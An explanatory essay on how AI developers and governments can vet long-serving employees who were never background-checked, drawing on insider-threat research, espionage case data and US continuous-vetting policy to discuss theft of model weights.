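# Vetting employees who were hired before vetting began

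## Why some employees have never been vetted

Vetting means checking a person's background, finances, contacts and conduct to decide whether to trust them with sensitive access. Intelligence agencies and armed forces vet recruits before their first day of work. Most private employers check much less, and most hold few secrets that a foreign government would send someone to steal. When an organisation acquires such secrets after hiring its staff, it writes a vetting rule and applies it to new applicants. Its existing employees remain unvetted, and some of them may be working for someone else.

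The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are in this position. Their chief asset is their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

An insider is anyone with authorised access, which they could misuse. By this definition, everyone with a working login is an insider, though nearly all of them are harmless. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word only for a person who betrays trust in ways that could cause harm. The wider definition suits vetting better because nobody knows at the time of a check which employees fit the narrower one.

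Once vetting has produced a file, an official or a panel compares it with written criteria and decides whether to grant, limit, refuse or withdraw access. This step is called adjudication. A large debt or a brother abroad proves nothing alone, and the criteria set how much weight it carries. An applicant who is refused doesn't get a job offer, but an employee who joined before the stricter rule took effect could lose work they have done for years. This makes the decision much harder for the adjudicator, even when the two files are identical.

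Many organisations avoid that decision by grandfathering, which means exempting existing staff from the new rule, either permanently or for a set time. This costs nothing at first and upsets nobody. But under a permanent exemption, the number of unvetted staff falls only as people leave. For illustration, if a company has 2,000 existing staff when its rule takes effect and one in ten of those remaining leaves each year, 1,458 unvetted staff remain after three years and 1,181 after five. Agents probably leave more slowly than this, since they have a reason to stay that other employees lack.

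### Checks before and after trust

Paul Martin, who used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute wrote a paper mainly about AI systems that might act as insiders. They build on a simple model of how organisations protect themselves against human insiders. An employer trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, and so accepts that the person could harm it. Martin and Mercer sort protective measures by whether they come before or after the employer gives that access.

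Pre-trust measures take place before a person is given access. The employer confirms the applicant's identity from documents, searches official records for past crimes and checks that the education and jobs on the application are real. It may also look for serious money trouble, psychological vulnerabilities or known ties to hostile groups. In-trust measures begin once the person has access. They include confidential channels for colleagues to report concerns, software that flags odd behaviour on the company's systems, and tools that detect data leaving those systems. The model lists governance and workplace culture separately, as foundations for both groups.

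Existing staff fit this scheme badly. Because they already have access, any check on them now is an in-trust measure by its timing, but much of what it has to cover is pre-trust material that nobody collected. The employer also cannot expect a late check to have the same result as one done before hiring. An applicant who dislikes the questions can walk away with little loss to either side, whereas an employee of five years has a contract and knowledge that denying access will not remove. However, the employer has more information for a late check than any applicant's file contains, because it has years of access records and managers who know the person.

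The long use of these measures makes their effectiveness seem more certain than it is. Martin and Mercer concede that personnel security, which includes vetting, relies heavily on custom and practice with limited empirical support, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is about to turn against their employer. An AI company that copies government vetting is therefore adopting an old and widespread practice that has not been proven to work.

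### How AI developers came to vet late

AI developers began as technology firms and hired like them. A software start-up checks whether an applicant can do the work and how soon they can begin, but it doesn't check whether a foreign intelligence service paid for their degree.

AI developers were still hiring when the threat of theft emerged. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). A year later Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, questioned insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers in coordination with the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) about staff who took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. His brother Edouard, the firm's technical chief, repeated a story about a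 security official at one laboratory who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared in China. The official was assuming that thieves would release what they stole.

This account warrants some caution. Gladstone named no laboratory, the story about the official passed through several people before it was published, and the State Department said the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. The account is also more than two years old. Still, it describes well enough the kind of workplace where a large part of today's staff got their jobs and first permissions.

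OpenAI was the first to change course publicly. In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had overhauled its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* describes tighter controls on sensitive information, biometric checks in the offices, more security personnel and "enhanced vetting of staff". The work had begun in 2024, when US authorities warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get at their data. It sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI claimed DeepSeek had built the model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had not commented on the claim.

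Distillation is a slightly odd trigger for vetting staff more closely, because it requires only access to the victim's product and no amount of vetting would have prevented it. But the episode seems to have persuaded OpenAI that somebody wanted its technology badly enough to take it. A person close to the security team told the newspaper that the company became "much more rigorous" as a result. "Enhanced vetting of staff" could mean a longer questionnaire for applicants or a check on every current employee, which are very different undertakings.

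### Where the leading developers stand

The usual scale for measuring an AI developer's security comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains that RAND researchers mapped 38 ways of attacking model weights, estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker, and derived five security levels. The scale starts with defence against opportunistic criminals. A developer at level 3 can keep out organised cybercrime groups and other attackers without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are for defence against governments, and a developer at level 5 can withstand the most capable of them, whether they attack through the network, the building, the supply chain or the staff. The SL5 Task Force, which brings AI companies and security specialists together to prepare for level 5, states that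 current best practice in the industry falls short of that level.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied how both developers protect themselves, as saying that they were "not even fully" at that level. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen's remedies, which include restricting what employees can access, could slow the development of new models.

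Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterised the assessments, and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise grade, since an outside assessor can miss both good and bad safeguards. Reuters could not independently confirm the story.

Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop sophisticated insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, it judged that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models, but it expressly excluded "sophisticated insiders" and attackers with state backing from that judgement. The August report again put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the current protections, along with state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer (a company training the most capable models) is currently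 secure against them. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) credits the passage for its honesty.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has used "sophisticated" to describe an insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. An engineer with no training in espionage can meet that definition. The definition also helps explain an apparent conflict, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes level 3 as a standard meant to disrupt insider threats as well as cybercrime. A company can have decent defences against employees without access to the weights but weak ones against employees who have it.

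### Why technical upgrades leave the gap open

Securing machines is a natural alternative to vetting staff, but it can miss an employee who works for a foreign service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls around the company's model weights. Several of them (hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and the rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved locations) serve largely to confirm that the person at the keyboard is the employee they appear to be, on a permitted machine in a permitted place. A stolen password alone would not pass these checks, but an employee working for a foreign service would, because the login, laptop and desk are their own.

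Other controls on the list do constrain authorised people. A cap on outgoing bandwidth slows the copying of a very large file no matter who starts it, and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights forces a thief to deceive or recruit a colleague. These controls are the best starting point for arguing that engineering matters more than vetting, which is a good argument but a limited one.

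Access controls are less effective against long-serving employees. Martin and Mercer point out that insiders understand the organisation and its security regime, and may have authority over others. A two-person rule is less effective when one person manages the other. Employees also tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old permissions when they change jobs, a pattern known as privilege creep. Those who mean harm often find ways to get more access than their role allows. Martin and Mercer conclude that access controls are never watertight and that a determined insider can usually find a way round them.

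Length of service makes this worse, because a late vetting rule is most likely to exempt the earliest hires. At a company that has grown quickly, they often run teams or built the systems that everyone else uses, and some of them will help design the new controls. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of its ten controls from the public version of the August report, without identifying which six. The engineers who maintain those controls presumably know which ones they are, while an outside attacker has to guess.

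A company can tighten every technical control and still have an unvetted employee with valid credentials for the improved system. The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a technical standard for level 5, has a separate working group on personnel security. The task force wants American developers to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of choosing to. A company that did so would have those same months to decide what to do about its existing employees.

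### Three separate questions about existing staff

The question "Is anyone here a spy?" is too broad to build a programme on, because it combines three questions that need different evidence.

A planted agent is someone who was already working for an outside party when the company hired them. Most of the evidence is in the person's past: identity papers, degrees, former employers and unexplained gaps. A capable intelligence service will have prepared that record expecting it to be checked.

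An employee may become an agent after being hired. An outside party may approach and turn them, or they may decide alone to steal or offer secrets, in which case they are usually called a volunteer. Even the most thorough check at hiring could not have found either kind, since there was nothing yet to find. The evidence appears during employment, such as new money, new contacts, or files opened without a reason. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. They also warn that the best insiders may never come to light. A planted agent with professional support seems likelier to stay hidden than an angry employee acting alone, so the known cases may well understate how many plants there are.

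Vetting also looks for pressure that somebody might later use to turn an employee, such as heavy debts or a family within reach of a foreign government. An employee under such pressure has done nothing wrong and may never do so. Help with the debt, or a role further from the weights, may be the sensible response, and an adjudicator who treats vulnerability as guilt will punish loyal people for their circumstances. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a clean history that the employee was not a plant when hired, and then assume that they have not been compromised since.

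## When insiders begin working for someone else

A background check covers a person's life up to the day of the check. It can expose an insider only if that person has already begun working for an outside party, or at least preparing to. Planted agents begin before they are hired. Agents recruited in post by an outside party, and volunteers, who act on their own initiative, begin after they are hired and leave different evidence.

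Some planted agents apply under a false or borrowed identity. A careful employer can catch them by finding that the university has no record of the student, or that the person who turns up for work isn't the one from the video interview. Others apply under their own name, with a real degree and real former employers, and conceal only that they also work for someone else. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuban intelligence when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Colleagues may see no change in such a person's spending or habits, because the arrangement began before the job.

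Private employers have little chance of detecting a concealed relationship. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies counter economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) says that a technology company has no way of knowing whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese army. This is slightly overstated, since an applicant might agree to share their bank records, but they would be unlikely to disclose the account that receives the second salary.

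An employee recruited as an agent may start making unexplained trips or taking more interest in other teams' work, but these signs can look innocent. Lyons describes how Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, recruited an employee of American Superconductor in 2011 to hand over his employer's source code for turbine software. Sinovel's orders accounted for more than 70% of American Superconductor's revenue, so an employee in touch with Sinovel would have seemed to be doing his job.

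An insider who volunteers may steal for a while before making any outside contact. The first trace is often in the employer's access logs, so a background investigator who interviews neighbours and reads credit reports would miss it.

### What the case collections show

Two government bodies have gathered enough cases to compare these groups. One of them, Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), covered 120 cases from public and private organisations in the UK in its 2013 Insider Data Collection Study. In 76% of the cases, the employee decided without outside prompting to misuse access they already had. Another 6% were deliberate infiltration, where the person sought the job in order to abuse it. At most 18%, then, involved employees whom somebody else recruited after they joined.

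These shares describe insiders in general, few of whom were spies. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, a guide that draws on the centre's case collection, sorts most computer misuse into five groups: helping outside hackers break in, removing sensitive information, looking up records illegally or corrupting a process, sabotage, and fraud. The collection would cover both a payroll clerk who pays an invented supplier and an engineer who sells designs to a foreign government. Such clerks rarely need a recruiter, which raises the share of insiders who acted alone. An AI developer worried about foreign intelligence services should expect a different mix, probably with more recruitment and infiltration.

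The American collection covers only espionage. The Pentagon set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had betrayed American codes for about 20 years. Its researchers keep a database of Americans who spied or tried to. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) includes 173 people, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) includes 209.

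Herbig's team built the records mainly from newspapers, biographies and other open sources, and several coders entered each person's details using a common codebook. As well as people convicted of espionage, the database includes those who defected, died before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, provided there was clear evidence that they had spied. Herbig grouped everyone by the year they began spying and compared simple percentages, since 209 people are too few for a more elaborate analysis.

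The most recent group, 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, is the most useful for judging present risks. Of these, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 60% of the recruits, and family or friends recruited the rest. Intelligence services therefore recruited roughly a quarter of the whole group, so the popular picture of a spy whom a foreign officer spots and patiently cultivates fits a minority of the known cases. Volunteers most commonly started by contacting a foreign embassy.

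Herbig divides cases by who made the first move. For vetting, what matters is whether that move came before or after the job offer, so the 40% can't be read as a count of people who turned after being hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Montes before the agency hired her, and a volunteer could likewise offer their services to a foreign government before applying for a sensitive job. Of these figures, only CPNI's 6% directly measures how many insiders joined intending harm.

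Age gives some idea of how far into their careers people start spying. Of those who began in 1990 or later, 51% were at least 40 and another 33% were in their thirties. More than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30, many of them servicemen who were not very good at spying. The more recent spies had mostly worked for years before they began, which fits the idea that employees turn in mid-career. But age is a poor substitute for length of service, since a 45-year-old may have been hired recently.

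Herbig also found that 68% of the recent group received no payment, partly because a quarter were caught before they had passed anything on. An investigator who checked the unpaid members' bank accounts for unexplained income would have found none from spying. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% among those who began in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were a motive for 22%. A recheck built around finances would therefore focus on a motive that has become less common.

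Herbig's sample also differs from the staff of an AI company. She studied American citizens, and three-quarters of the recent group were civil servants. AI developers employ many engineers from abroad, and her figures would not include a foreign citizen who stole from such a company.

### The insiders nobody counts

Both collections contain only insiders who were caught. Herbig acknowledges that there are certainly more cases that the authorities have not made public, and others that nobody has uncovered. Some of the 36 people added to the database after the 2008 report had begun spying much earlier but had not yet been discovered.

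The record of corporate cases is probably even less complete. Lyons says companies that detect a theft keep quiet because public ones fear for their share price, small ones can't afford the litigation, and any that sell in China risk retaliation. Accounting rules help to hide the losses, because a company has to disclose a loss only if it is probable and can be estimated, and hardly anyone can put a price on a stolen design. He says the Justice Department brings 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. That estimate of thousands is less persuasive than his explanation for the silence, because he has reasons to stress the size of the problem (he was asking Congress for new laws and runs a group that works on it) and he also says that nobody has good information on the volume.

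The shares among caught insiders probably differ from the shares among all insiders, because planted agents with professional support are likely to be harder to catch.

If CPNI's 6% is the planted share of known cases, and an insider who turned after joining is *k* times as likely to get caught as a planted agent, then the true planted share is 6*k* ÷ (6*k* + 94). Planted agents would make up 24% of all insiders if *k* is 5 and 39% if it is 10, and would reach half only if *k* is about 16. These values are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real one. Most insiders could still have turned after joining even if many planted agents go uncaught, but infiltration would then not be rare.

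### Ding at Google and the Saudi recruits at Twitter

Technology companies have had few public cases with reliable dates. The table lists four employees from three companies. Juries convicted Ding and Abouammo. The entries for Alzabarah and Alfozan are allegations, because Alzabarah fled before prosecutors charged him and has not stood trial, and Alfozan is awaiting trial.

| Employee | Hired | First known contact | First known act | Discovery |
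|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | November 2013 | 2014 | December 2014 | FBI interview in October 2018 |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | August 2013 | Early 2015 | May 2015 | December 2015 |
| Linwei Ding, Google | 2019 | June 2022 | May 2022 | December 2023 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | July 2025 | 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 |

The Twitter case is the clearest example of an employee being recruited after he was hired. Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, a job that brought him into contact with Saudi officials. In 2014 he met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. The aide gave him an expensive watch in London that December, and within about a week Abouammo had looked up the account of a prominent critic of the Saudi government. He left Twitter in 2015, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered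 Saudi agent.

Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running and had no need to see users' personal details. Prosecutors say he flew to Washington in May 2015 to meet the same aide and began looking up accounts within days of returning, eventually more than 6,000. Twitter confronted him in early December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day.

A check on Abouammo when he joined could have established that his job would attract Saudi attention, but there was no relationship to discover. The same seems to be true of Alzabarah. Twitter's own logs recorded both employees accessing users' accounts that had nothing to do with their work, and those records exposed them, or could have.

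Ding is harder to classify. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems it uses to train AI models. According to his indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. He copied the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The first recorded approach from a Chinese company came the following month, when its chief executive offered him a job as chief technology officer. Ding looks like a volunteer because he was already copying files when the offer arrived, but he would be a recruit if there had been an earlier conversation that left no record.

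By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China while still drawing his Google salary. Lyons finds it striking that when Ding pitched the company to investors there, he advertised the stolen designs, including those for Google's sixth-generation AI chip, as its selling point. Google noticed further uploads in early December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work. Google learned of his investor pitch late that month, after he had resigned. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

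In 2023, Ding would presumably have passed a repeat of his pre-employment check, which would have confirmed his degree and searched for a criminal record. A recheck that asked about outside jobs and company directorships and searched Chinese-language sources for his name would have had a fair chance of finding the evidence, which was public and less than a year old.

In these three cases, the first known act came between one and three years after hiring. Three cases can't establish a typical interval, and the interval might differ in thefts that companies kept quiet. But all three are consistent with CPNI's finding that most insiders turn against their employer after they are hired.

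### Alfozan at OpenAI

The most recent case involves an AI developer. OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On or about 30 September 2026, the company's staff found an encrypted audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to use the room. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

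Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that a specialist team found the recorder while sweeping the room for bugs; vetting played no part in the discovery. The company then put a camera in the room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), it recorded Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

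Prosecutors have charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage, but much of what they have told the court concerns Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying WIRED's reporting, says he was allegedly in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to come home for a job on a new AI project. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers.

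Alfozan's lawyers have had some success disputing this account. They argued in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. They said his personal computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI during September, many covering possible trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

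The next day, prosecutors asked for his return to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December. He has not been convicted of any crime, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

Even if the prosecution proves every allegation, the case does not show that grandfathering failed, because Alfozan was a recent hire, not a long-serving employee whom a new rule had exempted. He joined in the same summer that the Financial Times reported OpenAI's "enhanced vetting of staff", after an overhaul that had started in 2024, so he may have gone through the stricter checks or only just missed them.

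It is also unclear which kind of insider he would be. If the WhatsApp contact really began at the start of 2025, about six months before OpenAI hired him, that might suggest he was a planted agent. But the messages described in court concern a job offer, and a relative or former colleague could send similar messages to any talented engineer abroad. He could also have planted the recorder for reasons of his own. A vetting officer who had read those messages in July 2025 would have learned that influential people in his home country wanted to employ him, and would have had to decide whether that was a reason to turn him down. His five years at Meta would have been reassuring.

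### Anthropic's warning to investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, it wrote in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

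Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the mention of a danger means little. The wording about false identities means more because it reports something that has already happened, whereas the warning about pressure on employees describes only what could happen.

Known attempts to get hired at Anthropic under false identities do not show how many planted agents succeeded, because Anthropic knows only about the applicants it recognised and presumably turned away. Some of them may have had no interest in AI secrets. North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at many American companies under stolen identities, largely to earn wages for their government. They are still planted agents, because they work for an outside party from the start, and checking the identities of existing staff would be a good way to find them. Such a check would not help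 with an employee who has genuine documents and whom an outside party approaches later.

Anthropic seems to have prepared for that possibility too. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff.

### What a single catch-up check can find

If a company that has never vetted its existing staff checks everyone once, how much the check achieves depends on how many insiders have already turned by then.

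Suppose a group of existing staff produces 100 insiders in the ten years after joining. Six are planted agents, in line with CPNI's share, and the other 94 turn at an even rate over the decade. Nobody has left by the end of the third year, when the company checks everyone and exposes every insider who has turned by then. It finds the six planted agents and about 28 others, or 34 of the 100. If half of the insiders had been planted, the same check would have found 65, and the difference comes entirely from when people turned. Every number here is an assumption, and the perfect check is a very generous one.

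In the real cases, too, what a recheck would have found depends on when it was done. If Google had rechecked Ding in January 2022, when he had worked there for over two years, nothing in the known record suggests it would have found anything. Eighteen months later, he was running a company in China. At Twitter, Alzabarah fled only about six months after his first alleged look-ups, so even a thorough check every January would have missed the whole episode.

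A late check achieves more if it concentrates on the years since the person joined. Asking about outside work, new foreign contacts and travel in that time may reveal that an employee has begun working for someone else. Only repeating the standard applicant checks will mostly help find people who joined intending to abuse their access, the smallest group in CPNI's figures.

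## How governments recheck people who already hold clearances

Governments have been rechecking their own staff for much longer than AI developers have. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates people for most of the federal government. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), the agency had about 4.18 million employees and contractors under continuous vetting in the 2025 fiscal year, with automated record checks that run throughout a person's employment and raise alerts. Many of these people received their clearances under an older system that repeated the investigation every five or ten years, and the government had to move them to the new one while they kept working.

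### From questionnaire to clearance

An agency first rates how much damage someone in a given job could do, and the rating determines how deep the investigation goes. The candidate then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses, employers, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use, and signs releases that let investigators obtain records. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

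DCSA compares the candidate's answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator then applies the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which has been in force since June 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use.

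Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. For instance, a brother who works for a foreign government counts against a candidate, but the adjudicator also considers which government it is and how close the siblings are. If the adjudicator still has doubts after weighing the whole record, they must resolve them in favour of national security by refusing the clearance.

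The same guidelines apply to every later decision about that person. An adjudicator can give credit for years of good conduct, but long service does not exempt anyone from them.

### What cleared people must report

Between investigations, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 requires people with clearances to report changes in their own lives. They must get approval before private trips abroad, and report any contact with a foreign intelligence service and any continuing relationship with a foreign citizen that involves affection or personal obligation. They must also report arrests, blackmail attempts and debts more than 120 days overdue. People with Top Secret clearances have to report more, including foreign business interests, foreign bank accounts and unusual gains of $10,000 or more. The directive also requires everyone with a clearance to report certain behaviour by colleagues, such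 as unexplained wealth.

A spy will not report their own handler. The duty is still useful, because it makes concealment a breach in its own right. If someone with a Top Secret clearance ran a company abroad without reporting it, as Linwei Ding did while at Google, their agency could act on the silence alone, without having to prove that any file had left the building. Under ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, agencies should also suspend or deny access, where appropriate, if someone is unwilling to comply with the reporting rules. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and OPM is the government's personnel office.)

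### Reinvestigation and the backlog

The government traditionally repeated the background investigation every ten years for people with a Secret clearance and every five for those with Top Secret, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon). Standards issued in 2012 shortened the Secret interval to five years, but the government put off applying the change, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

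Even the five-year recheck for Top Secret clearances would have come too late for Ding and the two Twitter employees, who all began their misconduct well before their fifth year on the job.

Agencies also struggled to keep to the schedule. GAO found that the share of agencies meeting the 195-day target for completing reinvestigations fell between 2012 and 2016. By April 2018, about 725,000 investigations, both new and repeat, were waiting. The queue had fallen to about 210,000 by March 2021, partly because agencies were doing fewer reinvestigations. Officials had let agencies postpone them for people under automated checks, and from February 2020 agencies could accept enrolment in a good enough programme of automated checks in place of a reinvestigation.

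### What continuous vetting checks

The replacement for reinvestigation is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of all federal vetting that began in March 2018. It grew out of continuous evaluation, which used automated checks meant to fill the gap between reinvestigations. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) lists seven categories of record: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports, and commercial public records such as court judgments and bankruptcies. Some checks run daily and others monthly. None covers social media, although investigators may look at public posts during a background investigation.

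ODNI's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020) requires agencies to add information they hold themselves: security violations, internal misconduct cases, monitoring of activity on agency computers, and reports from the clearance holder or others. For an employer worried about theft of files, this internal information is probably more valuable than the seven categories, since no credit report would have revealed the look-ups at Twitter.

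ODNI treats an alert as a lead, and agencies must follow it up and apply the guidelines before acting on it. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the agency first assesses whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, then investigators and adjudicators gather the facts and decide about the clearance. Private contractors can do much of the preparatory work, but only a federal employee may approve a decision to suspend or revoke a clearance.

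### An invented alert, from debt to decision

Suppose Dana, an engineer at a defence contractor, received a Secret clearance in 2023. In 2026 her husband loses his job and she falls behind on a car loan and two credit cards. She tells nobody at work. By September she owes $23,000 and has paid nothing for more than 120 days.

Dana's lenders report her missed payments to a credit bureau. The automated check finds them and compares them with a fixed rule, without affecting her credit score. *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, gives the example of an alert for debts totaling more than $20,000 and unpaid for more than 120 days. Dana's debts exceed both limits, so DCSA receives an alert.

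An analyst confirms that the debts are Dana's, since a similar name or a mistyped number can attach a stranger's record to her file. The analyst also looks for an earlier report of the debts. If Dana had declared them when they became reportable, DCSA would count the alert as already known. Because she did not, DCSA counts it as new and asks her to explain. If her answers leave gaps, DCSA can order further investigation.

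A federal adjudicator then applies the guideline on finances. Much of the evidence helps Dana: the job loss was outside the couple's control, and she can produce a repayment plan and a letter from a debt counsellor. Her silence falls under the guideline on personal conduct and may well trouble the adjudicator more than the debt. Under ODNI's 2020 standards, the adjudicator can close the alert with no action, attach a condition or waiver to her clearance, or suspend or revoke it. Dana probably keeps her clearance on condition that she sends proof of her payments. She would be in far more trouble if she had paid off the whole debt in one day and could not say where the money came from.

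On the old schedule, Dana's next reinvestigation would have begun in 2033. By then she might have repaid the debt, or someone looking for a recruit might have learned of it and offered to help her pay it.

### Enrolling people who already had clearances

The US government's rollout of continuous vetting is the closest administrative model for vetting existing staff, because it applied a new form of checking to people already in their jobs. In the first phase, in December 2016, ODNI told more than 70 agencies to check the credit and criminal history of at least 5% of their staff eligible for Top Secret information. The Pentagon was already running a larger pilot, with 500,000 people enrolled by then. Later phases, which GAO describes, covered more people and more records.

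| Phase | People covered | Record checks | Effect on reinvestigation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase (guidance of December 2016) | At least 5% of staff eligible for Top Secret | Two | None; agencies did both | September 2017 |
| Trusted Workforce 1.25 (January 2021) | All national security staff | Three, plus available agency information | Postponed it | September 2021 |
| Trusted Workforce 1.5 (February 2020) | All national security staff | Seven, plus agency information | Met the requirement for it | September 2022 |
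| Trusted Workforce 2.0 | Everyone the government vets | Full continuous vetting | Replaces it | September 2028 |

Many agencies could not meet Trusted Workforce 1.5, so ODNI and OPM later created version 1.25 as an easier step. By October 2021, DCSA had enrolled every Pentagon clearance holder, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting.

Each step gave agencies a reason to cooperate, since those that ran more automated checks could do fewer reinvestigations. People enrolled in the automated checks still had to be reinvestigated if their files contained information that called their eligibility into question. For contractors, the government screened incoming reinvestigation requests for risk, deferred those that policy allowed, and immediately enrolled the people concerned (DCSA, 2020). Their existing clearances stayed valid in the meantime. Even people with access to the most tightly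 held intelligence could have their reinvestigations deferred. By October 2021, DCSA had deferred about 145,000 contractor reinvestigations in this way (DCSA, 2021).

Most clearance holders had already consented to continuous evaluation, because signing Standard Form 86 authorises it as well as the first investigation. To enrol someone, DCSA needed a signed copy of the 2010 version of the form or a later one, according to its *Industry Enrollment Guidance* (2021).

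In August 2018, DCSA began enrolling people automatically after adjudication. When it tried to enroll people who had been adjudicated earlier, many attempts failed because personal details in two databases did not match or the electronic form was missing. Employers then had to submit a new investigation request for each of those people. An AI developer could face the same problem with employees who joined when it had 50 staff and kept its personnel records in email.

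After national security staff, the government turned to "public trust" jobs, whose holders could damage confidence in the government without endangering national security. To be enrolled, these employees had to have completed a different form within the past five years, according to the CHCO Council's *Continuous Vetting for Non-Sensitive Public Trust Positions*. Agencies were supposed to have enrolled the whole group by September 2025 but had enrolled only 54% by June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials responsible for the reform. Low-risk staff come last, starting in the summer of 2027.

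An AI developer could copy this sequence, starting with a few checks on its most sensitive roles and adding more as it learns to handle the results. But the government was generally enrolling people who had already passed a background investigation, which a developer's existing staff have not done. If the developer set up only the automated alerts, it would learn about new arrests and debts but would not examine anything from before the hiring date. It would need to begin with a questionnaire and a first investigation, as DCSA did when it could not find someone's old form.

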